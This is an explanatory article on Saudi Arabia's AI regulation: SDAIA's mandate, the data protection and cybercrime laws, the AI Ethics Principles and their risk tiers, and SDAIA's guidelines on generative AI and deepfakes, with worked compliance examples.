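# Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles and its guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes

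## SDAIA and the law that applies to AI in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia steers artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through published guidance. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), a state body founded in 2019, writes most of it. Its best-known texts are the AI Ethics Principles, issued in final form in 2023, two 2024 guidelines on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or other content), and guidelines on deepfakes (synthetic media that imitates real people or events). Lawyers call such texts soft law because they set official expectations but carry no legal penalties of their own. A data protection statute, which SDAIA enforces, and a 2007 cybercrime statute are binding on people and companies that use AI, although neither is specific to it.

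### SDAIA's mandate and its three roles

King Salman created SDAIA on 30 August 2019 by Royal Order A/471, which appears in English in Amlak's *Royal Decrees*. SDAIA answers directly to the Prime Minister, and the Deputy Prime Minister chairs its board. Of the board's eight other founding members, four came from the economic ministries and four held security posts: the interior minister, the national security adviser, and the heads of General Intelligence and State Security. The order also set up a National Center for Artificial Intelligence and a National Data Management Office under SDAIA, and moved the existing National Information Center there. According to Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025), the National Information Center had belonged to the Ministry of Interior since 1979 and is the only body with the right to store government data.

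The powers came four months later, in Council of Ministers Resolution No. 292 of December 2019 (27/4/1441 in the Islamic calendar). According to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, the resolution made SDAIA the country's main authority for all data and AI matters. The law firm White & Case writes in a survey on JD Supra that SDAIA is to develop policies, governance mechanisms, standards and controls for data and AI, and to monitor compliance with them. White & Case also traces a general power to monitor and regulate AI to the royal order, but the English text of the order has no such clause, so the mandate seems to rest on Resolution No. 292.

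In practice, SDAIA promotes AI, writes guidance on using it responsibly, and enforces the data protection law, which limits how AI developers may use personal data. The national strategy it launched in October 2020 aims to put the kingdom among the top fifteen AI countries by 2030, with about 75 billion riyals ($20 billion) of investment, 20,000 specialists and 300 startups. SDAIA also runs government cloud services and widely used state apps. In 2026, which the Council of Ministers declared the "Year of Artificial Intelligence", it published a draft AI-First Policy that would make AI the default consideration in public services, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026). These roles give SDAIA close knowledge of the systems it oversees, but also a direct interest in their spread.

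### Statutes, regulations, policies and guidelines

Newcomers can easily misread the titles of Saudi official texts, so it helps to know who issues each kind of text and what can happen if someone breaches it.

The Council of Ministers and the King must both approve a statute (a "law" in official English translations). For example, according to Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Arabia new copyright law modernises KSA IP framework*, the Council approved the new Copyright Law on 27 January 2026, a royal decree followed on 2 February, the Official Gazette published it on 13 February, and it took effect on 12 August. Statutes can create crimes, fines and rights to compensation.

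An implementing regulation fills in a statute's details, and the statute names who writes it. SDAIA's president writes the one for the data protection law and had to coordinate with seven other bodies, including the central bank and the cybersecurity authority. The regulation is as binding as the law, because the same fines apply to a breach of either, but it is easier to change because amending it needs no new royal decree. In October 2026 SDAIA opened a consultation on amendments to the regulation, as Al Watan reported in *سدايا تطرح تعديلات لائحة حماية البيانات الشخصية* (2026).

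SDAIA issues policies under its general mandate, and lawyers disagree about their legal force. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists the National Data Management Office's data policies among the frameworks that govern AI, and says the office enforces them across the public sector. In *Saudi Arabia*, a guide to generative AI for businesses, Randall Walker of Hogan Lovells treats the office's policies and guidelines as not legally binding. Both may be right, because a policy can bind a ministry through the government's chain of command without exposing a private company to fines. The question matters for the draft Responsible AI Policy of April 2026, which addresses private companies and individuals as well as the state.

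Guidelines, principles and frameworks rank lowest because they only make recommendations. CMS regards SDAIA's AI texts of this kind as non-binding unless something links them to an enforceable law, which is often the case. Ignoring SDAIA's advice on handling personal data in a chatbot is not itself a legal violation, for example, but a company that does so may well be breaking the data protection statute, which carries a fine.

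### No AI statute, and a draft law with a misleading name

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that Saudi Arabia has enacted an AI-specific statute. CMS found neither a statute nor a formal legislative process to produce one. DGA Group's July 2026 inventory of new AI and data instruments consists of policies, frameworks, guidelines and consultation drafts. Morrison Foerster's running list of Saudi AI instruments, which includes the risk management framework that SDAIA launched that July, contains only strategy and guidance. The kingdom issued further guidance on 6 November, setting out AI principles for the media that call for disclosure of synthetic content, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia sets out AI principles for media* (2026).

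In April 2025 the government consulted on a draft Global AI Hub Law, which covers where data is stored and whose law governs it. The title regularly causes confusion because it could suggest a Saudi counterpart to the European Union's AI Act. CMS notes that the law contains no rules on AI systems or model governance, and that it remains a draft. It would let foreign entities store data in Saudi data centres under their own country's legislation, an arrangement known as a "data embassy". A European bank, for example, could keep customer records on servers in Riyadh under European law. The draft provides for three kinds of hub (private, extended and virtual), which differ in how they divide legal authority between the countries involved. Its connection with AI is commercial, because a country that wants to sell computing capacity to foreigners has to reassure them about the law that will apply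 to their data.

### The Personal Data Protection Law

The Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) is the binding law that applies most widely to AI. The Ministry of Investment (MISA) has published an English text, *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025). The law defines personal data as anything that could identify an individual, directly or indirectly, and expressly includes photos and videos. Processing means any operation on such data, manual or automated. These definitions cover much AI work, such as training a model on customer records, running face recognition, or making a synthetic video from someone's real pictures.

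The law applies to all processing inside the kingdom and to processing abroad of data about the kingdom's residents, so a foreign AI company with no Saudi office can fall under it. Article 33 leaves the supervising authority the difficult task of working out how to monitor and enforce the law outside the country. The law also covers data about dead people if it would identify them or a member of their family. Personal or family use is exempt as long as the user does not publish the data or disclose it to others. A face-swap kept on its maker's phone is probably exempt until the maker posts it on social media.

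Consent is the default condition for processing. The exceptions include the "legitimate interest" of a controller (whoever decides why and how to process the data), but this exception does not cover sensitive data such as health records, religious belief or biometrics used to identify someone. Article 10 lets a controller, such as an AI developer who collects material from the open web, gather publicly available data without going to the person concerned. But Article 6 does not list public availability as an exception to consent, so on the statute's wording the developer still needs consent or, if the data is not sensitive, a legitimate interest. Public bodies may also process data without consent for security purposes or to meet judicial requirements.

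The penalties come in two tracks:

- Disclosing or publishing sensitive data unlawfully, with intent to harm the person or to gain a personal benefit, is a crime under Article 35. The maximum is two years in prison, a fine of 3 million riyals (about $800,000), or both. The Public Prosecution brings these cases to court.
- Any other breach of the law or its regulations can bring a warning or a fine of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million) under Article 36, and up to double that for a repeat. Committees within SDAIA decide these cases.

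Victims can also sue for material or moral damage, and a court can confiscate the proceeds of a violation.

A royal decree of 16 September 2021 (No. M/19) enacted the Personal Data Protection Law, and a second decree amended it in March 2023, before it came into force. SDAIA numbers the amending decree M/148 in a statement carried by Riyadh Daily's *Specialized Committees Consider Personal Data Protection Law Violations in Saudi Arabia*, but DataGuidance's *Saudi Arabia* (2024) gives M/147. The law came into force on 14 September 2023 with a one-year grace period, according to Meenagh, Koroleva and Tucker's chapter for Latham & Watkins in *Artificial Intelligence Law* (2024). It has been fully enforceable since 14 September 2024.

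SDAIA enforces the PDPL, though outsiders can see little of that enforcement. In January 2026 it announced that its committees had issued 48 decisions over the previous year, all confirming violations. Riyadh Daily's *Personal Data Protection Law Committees to Impose Penalties on Confirmed Violations* lists among them the disclosure of personal data without legal justification. More fines and warnings followed in late June, as Akhbaar24's *"سدايا" تغرّم وتنذر جهات خالفت نظام حماية البيانات الشخصية* reported. The violations included direct marketing without explicit consent, failure to report a data leak within 72 hours, and failure to appoint a data protection officer. Okaz's longer report of the announcement does not give the number of decisions, any names or any amounts, and none of the violations it lists is specific to AI. These cases show that SDAIA will penalise ordinary data protection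 failures, but it is still unclear whether it would apply the PDPL to, for example, the training of a language model.

Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026) warns that a company has only five days to respond once it receives notice of an alleged violation, and sixty days to appeal to a court after it learns of the decision. Under the statute, SDAIA's president forms the committees, writes their rules of work, and must approve their decisions, personally or through a delegate, before they take effect. This gives some reason to qualify Clyde & Co's description of the committees as independent, since a company gets an independent review only when it appeals to a court.

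In the summer of 2026, SDAIA also consulted on standards for companies that would certify, audit or inspect other organisations' data processing. The PDPL already gives it the power to license such companies. Supervision of the law may eventually move to the National Data Management Office, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), but the change would be mostly internal because that office is part of SDAIA.

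### The Anti-Cyber Crime Law

The PDPL protects people's data. For impersonation and fabricated media the more direct instrument is the Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007, which contains no offence of making a deepfake. Prosecutors would have to reach one through what its maker did with it, and three articles are the likeliest routes:

- Article 3 covers defaming or harming others by means of information technology, and invading privacy by misusing camera phones and similar devices. The maximum is one year in prison and a fine of 500,000 riyals.
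- Article 4 covers obtaining money, property or a signed document through fraud or by using a false name or identity. The maximum is three years and 2 million riyals. A caller who clones an executive's voice to get a payment released would fit here.
- Article 6 covers producing, preparing, sending or storing material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy. The maximum is five years and 3 million riyals.

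In each case the court may impose the prison term, the fine or both. Meenagh and colleagues likewise expect the law's penalties to apply to anyone who uses an AI system to commit an offence under the law. According to Chambers, the National Cybersecurity Authority is responsible for enforcing the law, and the Public Prosecution takes offenders to court.

The three articles cover AI-made content unevenly. Fraud with a cloned voice and fake intimate videos are plainly criminal. But an undisclosed synthetic presenter in an advertisement may fall outside all three articles if it deceives viewers without defrauding or defaming anyone, and none of the articles requires AI-made content to be labelled. Article 6 is also broad enough to cover satire or political commentary that no one would mistake for real footage, because it depends on the material's effect on public order or morals, not on whether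 the material is false.

### Other rules, and the SDAIA documents in order

Several regulators have binding rules that apply to AI in their fields. The National Cybersecurity Authority's controls cover AI systems in the organisations it regulates. In August 2026 its board adopted a table of 26 violations with penalties of up to 25 million riyals, Akhbaar24 reported in *عقوبات تصل لـ25 مليوناً.. اعتماد 26 مخالفة للأمن السيبراني*. The central bank, the food and drug authority and the civil aviation authority apply their rules to AI in finance, health care and aviation.

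SDAIA's own AI documents form a separate series. The dates below come from Saudi Gazette (2022) for the first consultation, Meenagh and colleagues for the final AI Ethics Principles, White & Case for the generative AI guidelines and DGA Group for the AI-First Policy. Sources differ on two of the 2026 dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* gives 3 May as the closing date for the Responsible AI Policy consultation, while DGA Group has it running into June. Gowling WLG dates the risk management framework to April, but Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reported its launch on 14 July.

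- **September 2022:** AI Ethics Principles, consultation draft
- **September 2023:** AI Ethics Principles, final text
- **January 2024:** Generative AI guidelines, one for government entities and one for the public
- **September 2024:** Deepfakes Guidelines, consultation draft
- **April 2026:** Responsible AI Policy, consultation draft
- **May 2026:** Deepfakes Guidelines, announcement of a later text
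- **July 2026:** National AI Risk Management Framework, launch
- **July 2026:** AI-First Policy, close of consultation on the draft

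## The AI Ethics Principles, from the 2022 draft to the 2023 text

The AI Ethics Principles are SDAIA's guidance for all AI systems. They consist of seven principles, controls for each stage of a system's life, four risk tiers, and a voluntary scheme for measuring how well an organisation complies.

### The consultation and the version numbers

SDAIA opened the consultation with a LinkedIn post on 17 August 2022 and took comments until 1 September, according to DataGuidance. The better-known date of September 2022 comes from the Global AI Summit in Riyadh. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation* (2022) reported the announcement there on 14 September. SDAIA may have reopened the consultation at the summit, but it was more probably publicising the draft after comments had closed. Two years later, the head of its data office said only that SDAIA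 had presented the document at the summit (Alkhafji News, 2024).

SDAIA announced on social media in September 2023 that it had approved the final version, according to Tanya Jain's *Final Version of Artificial Intelligence Principles Approved* (2023) for the legal publisher Lexis Middle East. Lawyers have since labelled that text in three different ways. The law firm Al Tamimi calls the 2022 draft version 1.0 and the final text 2.0, and Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* also numbers the final text 2.0. Meenagh and colleagues cite the final text as version 1.0. White & Case's survey on JD Supra treats it as a draft that SDAIA has yet to issue.

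The cover of the Arabic original, SDAIA's *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2023), reads "First edition, September 2023". The "draft" label is therefore a mistake, and the numbering in "Version 2.0" includes the consultation draft.

Some differences between the English and Arabic texts change what an organisation has to do. The scope of the Arabic text covers public, private and non-profit bodies and individuals who develop or adopt AI. The English adds anyone affected by AI, including workers and consumers, although it is unclear what duties a consumer would have.

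### Seven principles across four stages

SDAIA divides a system's life cycle into four stages: planning and design, data preparation, building and performance measurement, and deployment and monitoring. Each principle has its own controls at each stage, for a total of 28 sets of instructions. A checklist at the back restates them as 75 questions, 28 of which concern planning. The controls apply mainly to the developer and the system's "owner", the English text's term for whoever runs or uses it.

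The fairness controls are the most precise. During planning, the developer identifies the people the system could harm, chooses fairness metrics, and sets the threshold at which a result counts as unfair. The developer must keep sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin, out of the model's inputs unless the system's accuracy or purpose makes that impossible. If so, the developer has to justify using the data and identify an alternative. Before launch, the model has to come within the threshold, or the developer must record why it failed. After launch, someone has to watch for results that drift outside the threshold. SDAIA leaves the choice of metrics and threshold to the developer, so two companies could hold the same model to very different standards.

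Privacy and security controls largely repeat the PDPL's duties to use as little personal data as possible, assess the impact before processing it, and restrict access to it. For AI specifically, SDAIA adds that developers should protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) against theft and test whether its outputs reveal personal data. A system that profiles individuals or groups needs either internal approval or a basis in a sector regulator's code of conduct. The chief data officer gives the internal approval in the Arabic text, while Meenagh and colleagues describe the English text as assigning it to a compliance officer.

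Under the humanity principle, designers should respect human rights and the kingdom's cultural values, and build systems that widen people's choices without deceiving or manipulating them. The designer has to write down during planning how the system will fit those rights and values, then check its results periodically once it is running. The checklist also includes a question on whether the system encourages users to become attached to it. SDAIA doesn't define the rights or the values, or say how to resolve conflicts between them, so developers have little to test a system against.

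The principle on social and environmental benefits has the weakest controls. Developers must consider social and environmental effects when they plan a system, and the owner must keep assessing them after launch, but the principle includes no measure of energy use or emissions. SDAIA's 2024 guide to AI ethics for executives is more concrete, citing an estimate that training one language model can emit as much carbon as making and using five cars.

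Reliability means that a system does what its designers intended, and safety means that it does not endanger people. SDAIA's example is a self-driving car that fails to recognise a living being. The developer has to test the system against unexpected events, and the people responsible must approve each important design decision so that it is clear afterwards who made it. Humans must oversee decisions that are irreversible or concern the preservation of life. The same passage includes a sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance. Meenagh and colleagues call it a prohibition, but the Arabic wording is closer to "should not", which is weaker than the language SDAIA uses for its banned tier.

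Under the transparency principle, people affected by a system should be able to learn how it reached a decision, in terms they can understand, and to complain. The system must have an information section that gives an overview of its decisions, and the developer must document its data sets. Before buying a system, an organisation must make sure it can obtain and trace all the documentation. However, the developer decides how much to tell each group of people. SDAIA accepts that some accurate methods are hard to explain, and it asks for a cost-benefit analysis to justify the level of explanation chosen.

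Under the accountability principle, a system's designers, developers and deployers should be identifiable and reachable. Responsible staff must approve the data before development and the model before launch, and authorised users must be able to intervene in the system's decisions. The English text makes these people "ethically responsible and liable", and Baker McKenzie notes that it extends to vendors and procurers. The Arabic text refers only to ethical responsibility.

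SDAIA does not always use the seven principles. Its 2024 guide for executives is based on the five principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and puts human values and fairness under one heading. Much of the substance is the same, but an executive who worked only from that guide would organise compliance under different headings from those in SDAIA's checklist.

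### The four risk tiers

The final text introduced a classification by risk:

| Tier | Examples given | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no risk | Spam filters | No restrictions, though SDAIA recommends compliance with the principles |
| Limited risk | Technical programs relating to function, development and performance | The principles apply |
| High risk | None, only a description: high risk to fundamental human rights | Pre- and post-conformity assessments, the principles, and any relevant legal requirements |
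| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, exploitation of children, distortion of behaviour that is likely to cause physical or psychological harm | A ban |

Legal summaries differ on whether systems in the lowest tier must comply with the principles. Al Tamimi, like Meenagh and colleagues, treats compliance as a recommendation. Jain writes that such systems face no restrictions "provided those systems are ethically compliant", which would make compliance a condition. The Arabic text supports the first reading because it explicitly rules out restrictions and then uses the verb "recommend". Jain's reading would also leave little difference between the lowest tier and the one above it, since the maker of a spam filter would have to follow the principles either way.

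The high-risk tier matters more and is the least complete. A conformity assessment checks that a system meets stated requirements, and "pre- and post-" most naturally means one check before the system goes into use and another afterwards. But SDAIA does not say who carries out the checks, against which standard, or what happens to a system that fails. As Meenagh and colleagues point out, the principles mention several other kinds of assessment without explaining this one. An organisation would probably have to put together its own conformity assessment from the ten tools in the annex, which include an ethical impact assessment, a fairness assessment and an audit of the algorithm.

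There is also no procedure for deciding which tier a system belongs to. The organisation that wants to use the system will usually decide, and it has a reason to choose a lower tier. The limited-risk example is so vague that it could describe almost any business software.

SDAIA also says that systems posing an unacceptable risk, which are banned, must comply with the ethics principles and the relevant legal requirements. This looks like a drafting error, because the requirement makes sense for the high-risk tier but not for systems that nobody may use.

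### The exemption that disappeared

According to Al Tamimi, the 2022 draft let a developer build a system that did not comply by showing good cause that its purpose was to maintain public health, protect people's lives or protect the kingdom's vital interests. DataGuidance describes a broader exception that excluded AI for public health and safety from the draft's scope altogether. On either account, a ministry building a tool to allocate hospital beds in an epidemic could have left out some or all of the fairness controls.

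The final text has no such provision. Al Tamimi infers that SDAIA now sees ethics as fundamental to all AI projects in the kingdom "without exception". The text became stricter on paper for hospitals and security agencies. "Vital interests" was the widest of the three grounds in the draft, and a government body could have applied it broadly.

But the reading goes too far as a description of SDAIA's whole approach. The revision that removed the exemption also released every low-risk system from the principles, a much larger exception by number of systems. The controls also contain smaller exceptions, such as one for sensitive data that is essential to a model. Because the principles carry no penalties, an exemption from them was worth less to organisations, and SDAIA gave up little by deleting it. SDAIA may just have wanted to avoid ruling on requests for waivers from unenforceable guidance.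 The tiers show more clearly that SDAIA moved from exempting certain purposes to asking for more where the possible harm is greater.

### Roles inside an organisation, measurement and badges

SDAIA tells organisations to appoint people to four roles:

- The head of the organisation or its chief data officer approves the AI ethics plan and the annual ethics report, assigns the other roles, and deals with SDAIA.
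- A compliance officer sets the ethics strategy and makes sure that the organisation and its suppliers follow data protection rules.
- A responsible AI officer runs the work from day to day, which includes writing the plan, setting performance indicators and training staff.
- An AI system assessor audits the systems, including the way the organisation buys them, and reports on the results.

The assessor can be a person or a company. The role description does not require the assessor to be independent of the developers, so a small firm could presumably ask a colleague of the developers to audit their model.

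SDAIA measures compliance through optional registration. It can review a registered organisation's checklist progress, internal or external assessment results, ethics targets, and level of compliance, including any badges the organisation already holds. It can then help with reports and recommend improvements. The main incentive is the badges, which reflect how mature an organisation's practices are. Al Tamimi thinks SDAIA means them to help users recognise trustworthy products. In 2023 SDAIA left the badge categories and how to earn them to a later guide.

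Lawyers describe SDAIA's role differently. Morrison Foerster calls it the "regulatory, supervisory, and enforcement authority" under the principles. Meenagh and colleagues find powers to audit and investigate in the English text but know of no specific power to enforce. The Arabic list of SDAIA's tasks is milder still: updating the principles, giving advice, measuring registered organisations, and coordinating with the government bodies that oversee each sector. The last task may have the most practical effect, because a sector regulator can put the principles into its own rules.

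### A worked example: screening loan applications

Suppose a Saudi bank wants a model that scores loan applicants and rejects those with the lowest scores. The bank first has to choose a risk tier. It could argue for limited risk because SDAIA gives no high-risk examples, but high risk is the safer choice because a model that discriminates can shut people out of credit. If the bank also scored applicants on their friends or social media posts, it would come close to the social scoring that SDAIA bans.

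*Planning.* The bank defines the model's purpose and sets a fairness threshold. SDAIA supplies no figure, so the bank might, for example, allow approval rates for equally creditworthy men and women to differ by at most three percentage points. The bank also carries out the impact assessment that the PDPL requires. Because the model profiles people, the bank obtains approval from its chief data officer or compliance officer, depending on which language version it follows.

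*Data preparation.* The bank checks that its past loan records do not systematically leave out any group, and removes sensitive data. Meenagh and colleagues note that credit data is sensitive under the English text, although the PDPL does not class it as sensitive and the Arabic definition does not list it. A bank working from the English text would therefore have to justify in writing its use of repayment history in a loan model, which would not be difficult, and look for an alternative.

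Sex and age are not on the Arabic list of sensitive data, so the rule on inputs does not exclude them, but the fairness principle forbids restricting a system to particular groups on those grounds. The bank has removed ethnic origin from the model's inputs, but it needs that data to check whether the model treats ethnic groups alike. It could store the data separately and use it only for testing, but it would then probably need applicants' consent under the PDPL.

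*Building.* Developers test the model against the threshold and against unusual cases, such as a sudden fall in incomes. SDAIA's list of fairness tools includes Veritas, which was developed for financial firms in a project led by Singapore's central bank. If a simpler model is slightly less accurate but lets staff explain a refusal, the bank has to weigh accuracy against explainability and record its reasons. The first conformity assessment takes place at this stage, and the responsible staff then sign off.

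During deployment and monitoring, applicants should know that an AI system handled their request, and be able to ask for the reasons and complain. The bank monitors approval rates, reports regularly on performance, and carries out the second conformity assessment. A loan refusal is usually reversible, so the strict rule on human oversight may not apply, but authorised staff must still be able to step in. The checklist also covers whether people who are harmed have a way to obtain compensation.

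If the bank skipped all of this, it would lose only the chance to earn a badge, unless it also broke the PDPL or the central bank's rules.

### Obligatory in some places, optional in others

Al Tamimi complains that the principles seem obligatory in some passages and optional in others, and says clarity on this is essential. The Arabic text supports this complaint. SDAIA defines an "adopting entity" as any public or private body or individual that must comply with the principles. Organisations "must" appoint people to the ethics roles, and high-risk systems have to undergo conformity assessments. One column of the checklist marks whether each question is binding on third parties.

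Elsewhere the wording is voluntary in tone. SDAIA says it aims to "help" organisations adopt ethical standards and to set guiding principles. Registration is optional and is meant to motivate organisations, and those that register can choose whether to submit reports.

The passages could be reconciled by treating the principles like a certification standard, which is optional but applies in full to anyone who adopts it. The English term "adopting entity" and the link between registration and measurement support that reading. The scope clause does not fit it, because it covers everyone who develops or adopts AI, whether or not they have signed up. A company that never registers therefore has duties under that clause, but SDAIA's scheme for measuring compliance does not cover it.

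## The guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes

The AI Ethics Principles apply to all kinds of AI. SDAIA later issued guidelines on generative AI, with one set for government and another for the public, as well as guidelines on deepfakes.

### Government data in generative AI tools

SDAIA published the government guideline on 10 January 2024. According to DataGuidance's *SDAIA publishes guidelines on generative AI for Government and general public*, it sets out the mandatory rules that already govern the use of government data in generative AI tools, and adds examples of common situations and a checklist. A ministry can therefore treat SDAIA's advice as voluntary, but must still follow the existing data, privacy and security rules.

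The government's classification of data determines whether an employee may enter it into a generative AI tool. Saudi rules use four levels: top secret, secret, restricted and public. They cover all data that public entities receive, produce or deal with, whatever its source or form, according to OECD's *Data Classification Regulations* (2025). CMS reads the guideline as prohibiting restricted data in generative AI tools. The prohibition must also apply to secret and top secret data, so employees may enter only public data.

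CMS also reports that a human must review all outputs. This is easy for a draft letter, but if "all" is meant literally, a ministry chatbot that answers thousands of citizens a day could not comply, because each answer goes straight to the person who asked.

The guideline also covers the use of AI in critical decisions and gives data offices a role in ethical and legal oversight, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published SDAIA Generative Artificial Intelligence Guidelines for Optimal Adoption in Government Entities*. Together with the review rule, this suggests that a tool could summarise a licence application, but an official would have to check the summary and make the decision.

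A newer edition dates from May 2025. Saud Al-Huwairini (2026), a media scholar at King Saud University, studied five SDAIA documents and found that this edition uses the language of obligation and assigns responsibilities clearly. He concludes that SDAIA moved from raising awareness in 2024 to governance in 2025. That conclusion is less certain, because his sample pairs the 2024 guideline for the public with the 2025 guideline for government, and SDAIA may write more firmly to ministries than to citizens.

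### Example: a restricted file and a public chatbot

On CMS's reading, a ministry employee could not use a public chatbot to summarise a report marked "restricted". Pasting in only a few pages would not be allowed either, since the classification rules apply to data in any form. Deleting people's names might solve a problem under the PDPL, but the rest of the text would still be restricted.

In its guideline for the public, SDAIA warns that generative AI services use what people type as training data and may later expose it to others. It is then hard to find out whether anything has leaked or to make the model "forget" it. Turning off training in the chatbot's settings would reduce this risk, but the file would still leave the ministry's systems.

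The employee could ask the data office whether the ministry has its own tool approved for restricted material. SDAIA's guideline for the public warns specifically against entering classified information into external tools, so a system the ministry hosts itself may be acceptable. The employee could also ask whoever is responsible for the report to prepare a version fit for publication. Either way, the employee should check the summary against the report, and anyone using the summary to award a contract should read the relevant pages.

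An employee who used the public chatbot anyway could break the classification rules and, if the report contained personal data, the PDPL.

### The guideline for the public

SDAIA's Arabic text of May 2025, *مبادئ الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي للعموم* ("Generative AI Principles for the Public"), applies to anyone in the kingdom who designs, develops, deploys, uses or is affected by generative AI. "The public" therefore includes companies and AI developers. The text covers both a student who asks a chatbot a homework question and the company that trained the chatbot, though only the company could carry out many of the measures.

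The two editions differ on legal status. White & Case, in JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker*, reports that the 2024 guidelines state that they are "for guidance purposes and are not obligatory". The May 2025 edition for the public has no such disclaimer. It tells developers and users that they "must" follow the principles, and its last page classifies it as a "regulatory" document. But it contains no penalties, so the stronger wording probably has little legal effect of its own.

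The 2025 edition lists seven risks, which match the headings White & Case gives for the 2024 text:

| Risk | Main remedies |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes and misrepresentation | Watermarks, identity checks on customers who rent computing power, screening of outputs, public awareness |
| Threats to safety | Filters on requests and outputs, less dangerous material in training data, identity checks before sharing risky scientific models |
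| False output ("hallucination") | Accuracy estimates, citations, warnings, labels, checking by users |
| Leaks of sensitive data | Workplace rules, staff training, user control over training and stored prompts |
| Cheating in exams and professional certification | Redesigned or in-person assessments, training, clear rules for students and teachers |
| Copyright and other intellectual property infringement | Licences for training material, permission from creators and payment to them |
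| Changing or inconsistent outputs | Labels on AI-written code, regular testing, attention to providers' updates |

Under the guidelines' fairness principle, developers and users are to test models carefully for bias in the code or algorithms, find out where the training data came from, and make sure the data is free of bias and represents minorities. The data requirements are unrealistic for most users, who cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, and even a developer could hardly show that a very large data set contains no bias. Comparing a system's results for different groups, as the AI Ethics Principles recommend, is more practical.

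To deal with false output, SDAIA wants public services to estimate the accuracy of information before displaying it and to cite sources. If a model cannot do so reliably, the service should show a warning, and SDAIA leaves the final check to users. But models can give wrong answers with high confidence, as SDAIA points out, so false information may appear without a warning.

For deepfakes, SDAIA proposes that companies supplying large amounts of computing power check their customers' identities much as banks do, for example by asking for passport details. This might deter a large fraud operation that rents servers, but would do little to stop someone who clones a voice on a home computer. SDAIA also wants AI services to screen their outputs for requests to transfer money and for the faces and voices of public figures. Such filters would catch some fraud but could also block satire or legitimate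 advertisements.

The copyright advice is similarly ambitious. The guidelines advise developers to license all copyrighted material in their training data, and customers to check whether a model was trained on such material. As an example of compensation, SDAIA cites Shutterstock, a stock-image company that lets contributors keep their work out of training data and pays them from a fund when their work is used.

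### The three dates of the Deepfakes Guidelines

SDAIA presented a draft of the Deepfakes Guidelines at the third Global AI Summit in Riyadh, according to a state news agency report republished by Bawaba AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on SDAIA Deepfakes Guidelines* dates the consultation from 18 September to 11 October 2024. Al Tamimi & Company gives 7 November as the closing date, so SDAIA may have extended the consultation.

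The next version is numbered SDAIA-P119 and dates from May 2025, according to Arab News' *SDAIA issues deepfakes guidelines to regulate responsible AI use* (2026). The date is plausible because SDAIA seems to have issued several texts together. The generative AI guideline for the public (SDAIA-P115) and the newer government guideline are also from that month.

But the publication attracted little notice. In October 2025, Anna Zeitlin, a partner at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, still described the deepfakes text as a consultation paper in Arab News' *Can Saudi Arabia outsmart AI deepfakes and set a global standard?*. Al-Huwairini's inventory of twelve AI documents on SDAIA's website omits the text, but the inventory is incomplete, as it also lacks the May 2025 guideline for the public.

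SDAIA announced the guidelines in May 2026, but it was more likely publicising a year-old text than issuing a new one. Arab News names SDAIA-P119, from May 2025, as the full document behind the announcement. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Fresh Guidelines to Regulate Deepfakes* says that the announced text "updates" the 2025 document, but identifies no changes.

It is also unclear what SDAIA changed after the consultation. The draft and the later text cover the same three malicious uses, six sectors for legitimate use, and four audiences. The draft included a risk assessment framework and a sample consent form, which press accounts of the later text do not mention. *Saudi Authority Issues Deepfake Guidelines to Address Risks and Promote Ethical Use* (Werner, 2024) describes the draft as advising content creators to use visible or digital watermarks. Arab News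 reports that creators must now use visible, tamper-resistant ones. SDAIA may have tightened the advice, or the two summaries may just describe the same advice differently.

### Malicious and legitimate uses

SDAIA does not treat deepfakes as harmful in themselves. What matters is the maker's intent and how the result is used. Arab News lists three malicious categories:

- **Impostor scams** imitate a trusted person to obtain money or information. SDAIA's example is an employee who transferred a large sum after fraudsters posed as a senior executive on a video call.
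- **Non-consensual manipulation** puts someone into explicit or compromising material without permission, which can lead to distress, damage to reputation or blackmail.
- **Disinformation and propaganda** show political figures saying things they never said. SDAIA warns of damage to "democratic processes", a phrase that probably comes from foreign guidance, since Saudi Arabia holds no national elections.

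Deepfakes have legitimate uses in marketing, entertainment, retail, education, health care and culture. These include making actors look younger with their consent, preserving endangered dialects, and restoring the voices of people with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away speech.

Harmful and legitimate deepfakes can use the same technique, so consent and disclosure are the main ways to tell them apart. These do not settle every case, since a satirist rarely has a politician's consent, and a documentary maker may protect a witness by giving them a synthetic face. An auditable consent record, which SDAIA recommends, could expose that witness if it leaked.

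### Advice to four audiences

*Developers* should follow Saudi and foreign privacy law, document their models, keep humans involved at critical stages, and build in systems that flag misuse. They should also embed unobtrusive digital watermarks in what their tools produce and let people ask for their likeness to be removed from training data. That request is easiest to meet before training, because deleting someone's recordings afterwards does not remove what the model has learned from them. SDAIA's guideline for the public acknowledges how hard it is to remove learned information from a model.

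*Content creators* must not use deepfakes for fraud, impersonation or defamation, much of which the Anti-Cyber Crime Law already punishes. They should obtain explicit consent before using anyone's likeness, keep auditable records, mark all synthetic content visibly, and distribute it through secure channels. SDAIA also recommends recording originals with cryptographic hashes and a blockchain. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. A blockchain stores the code in a shared record that is hard to alter. Anyone with the original code can then tell whether the file has changed, but not whether the original was truthful.

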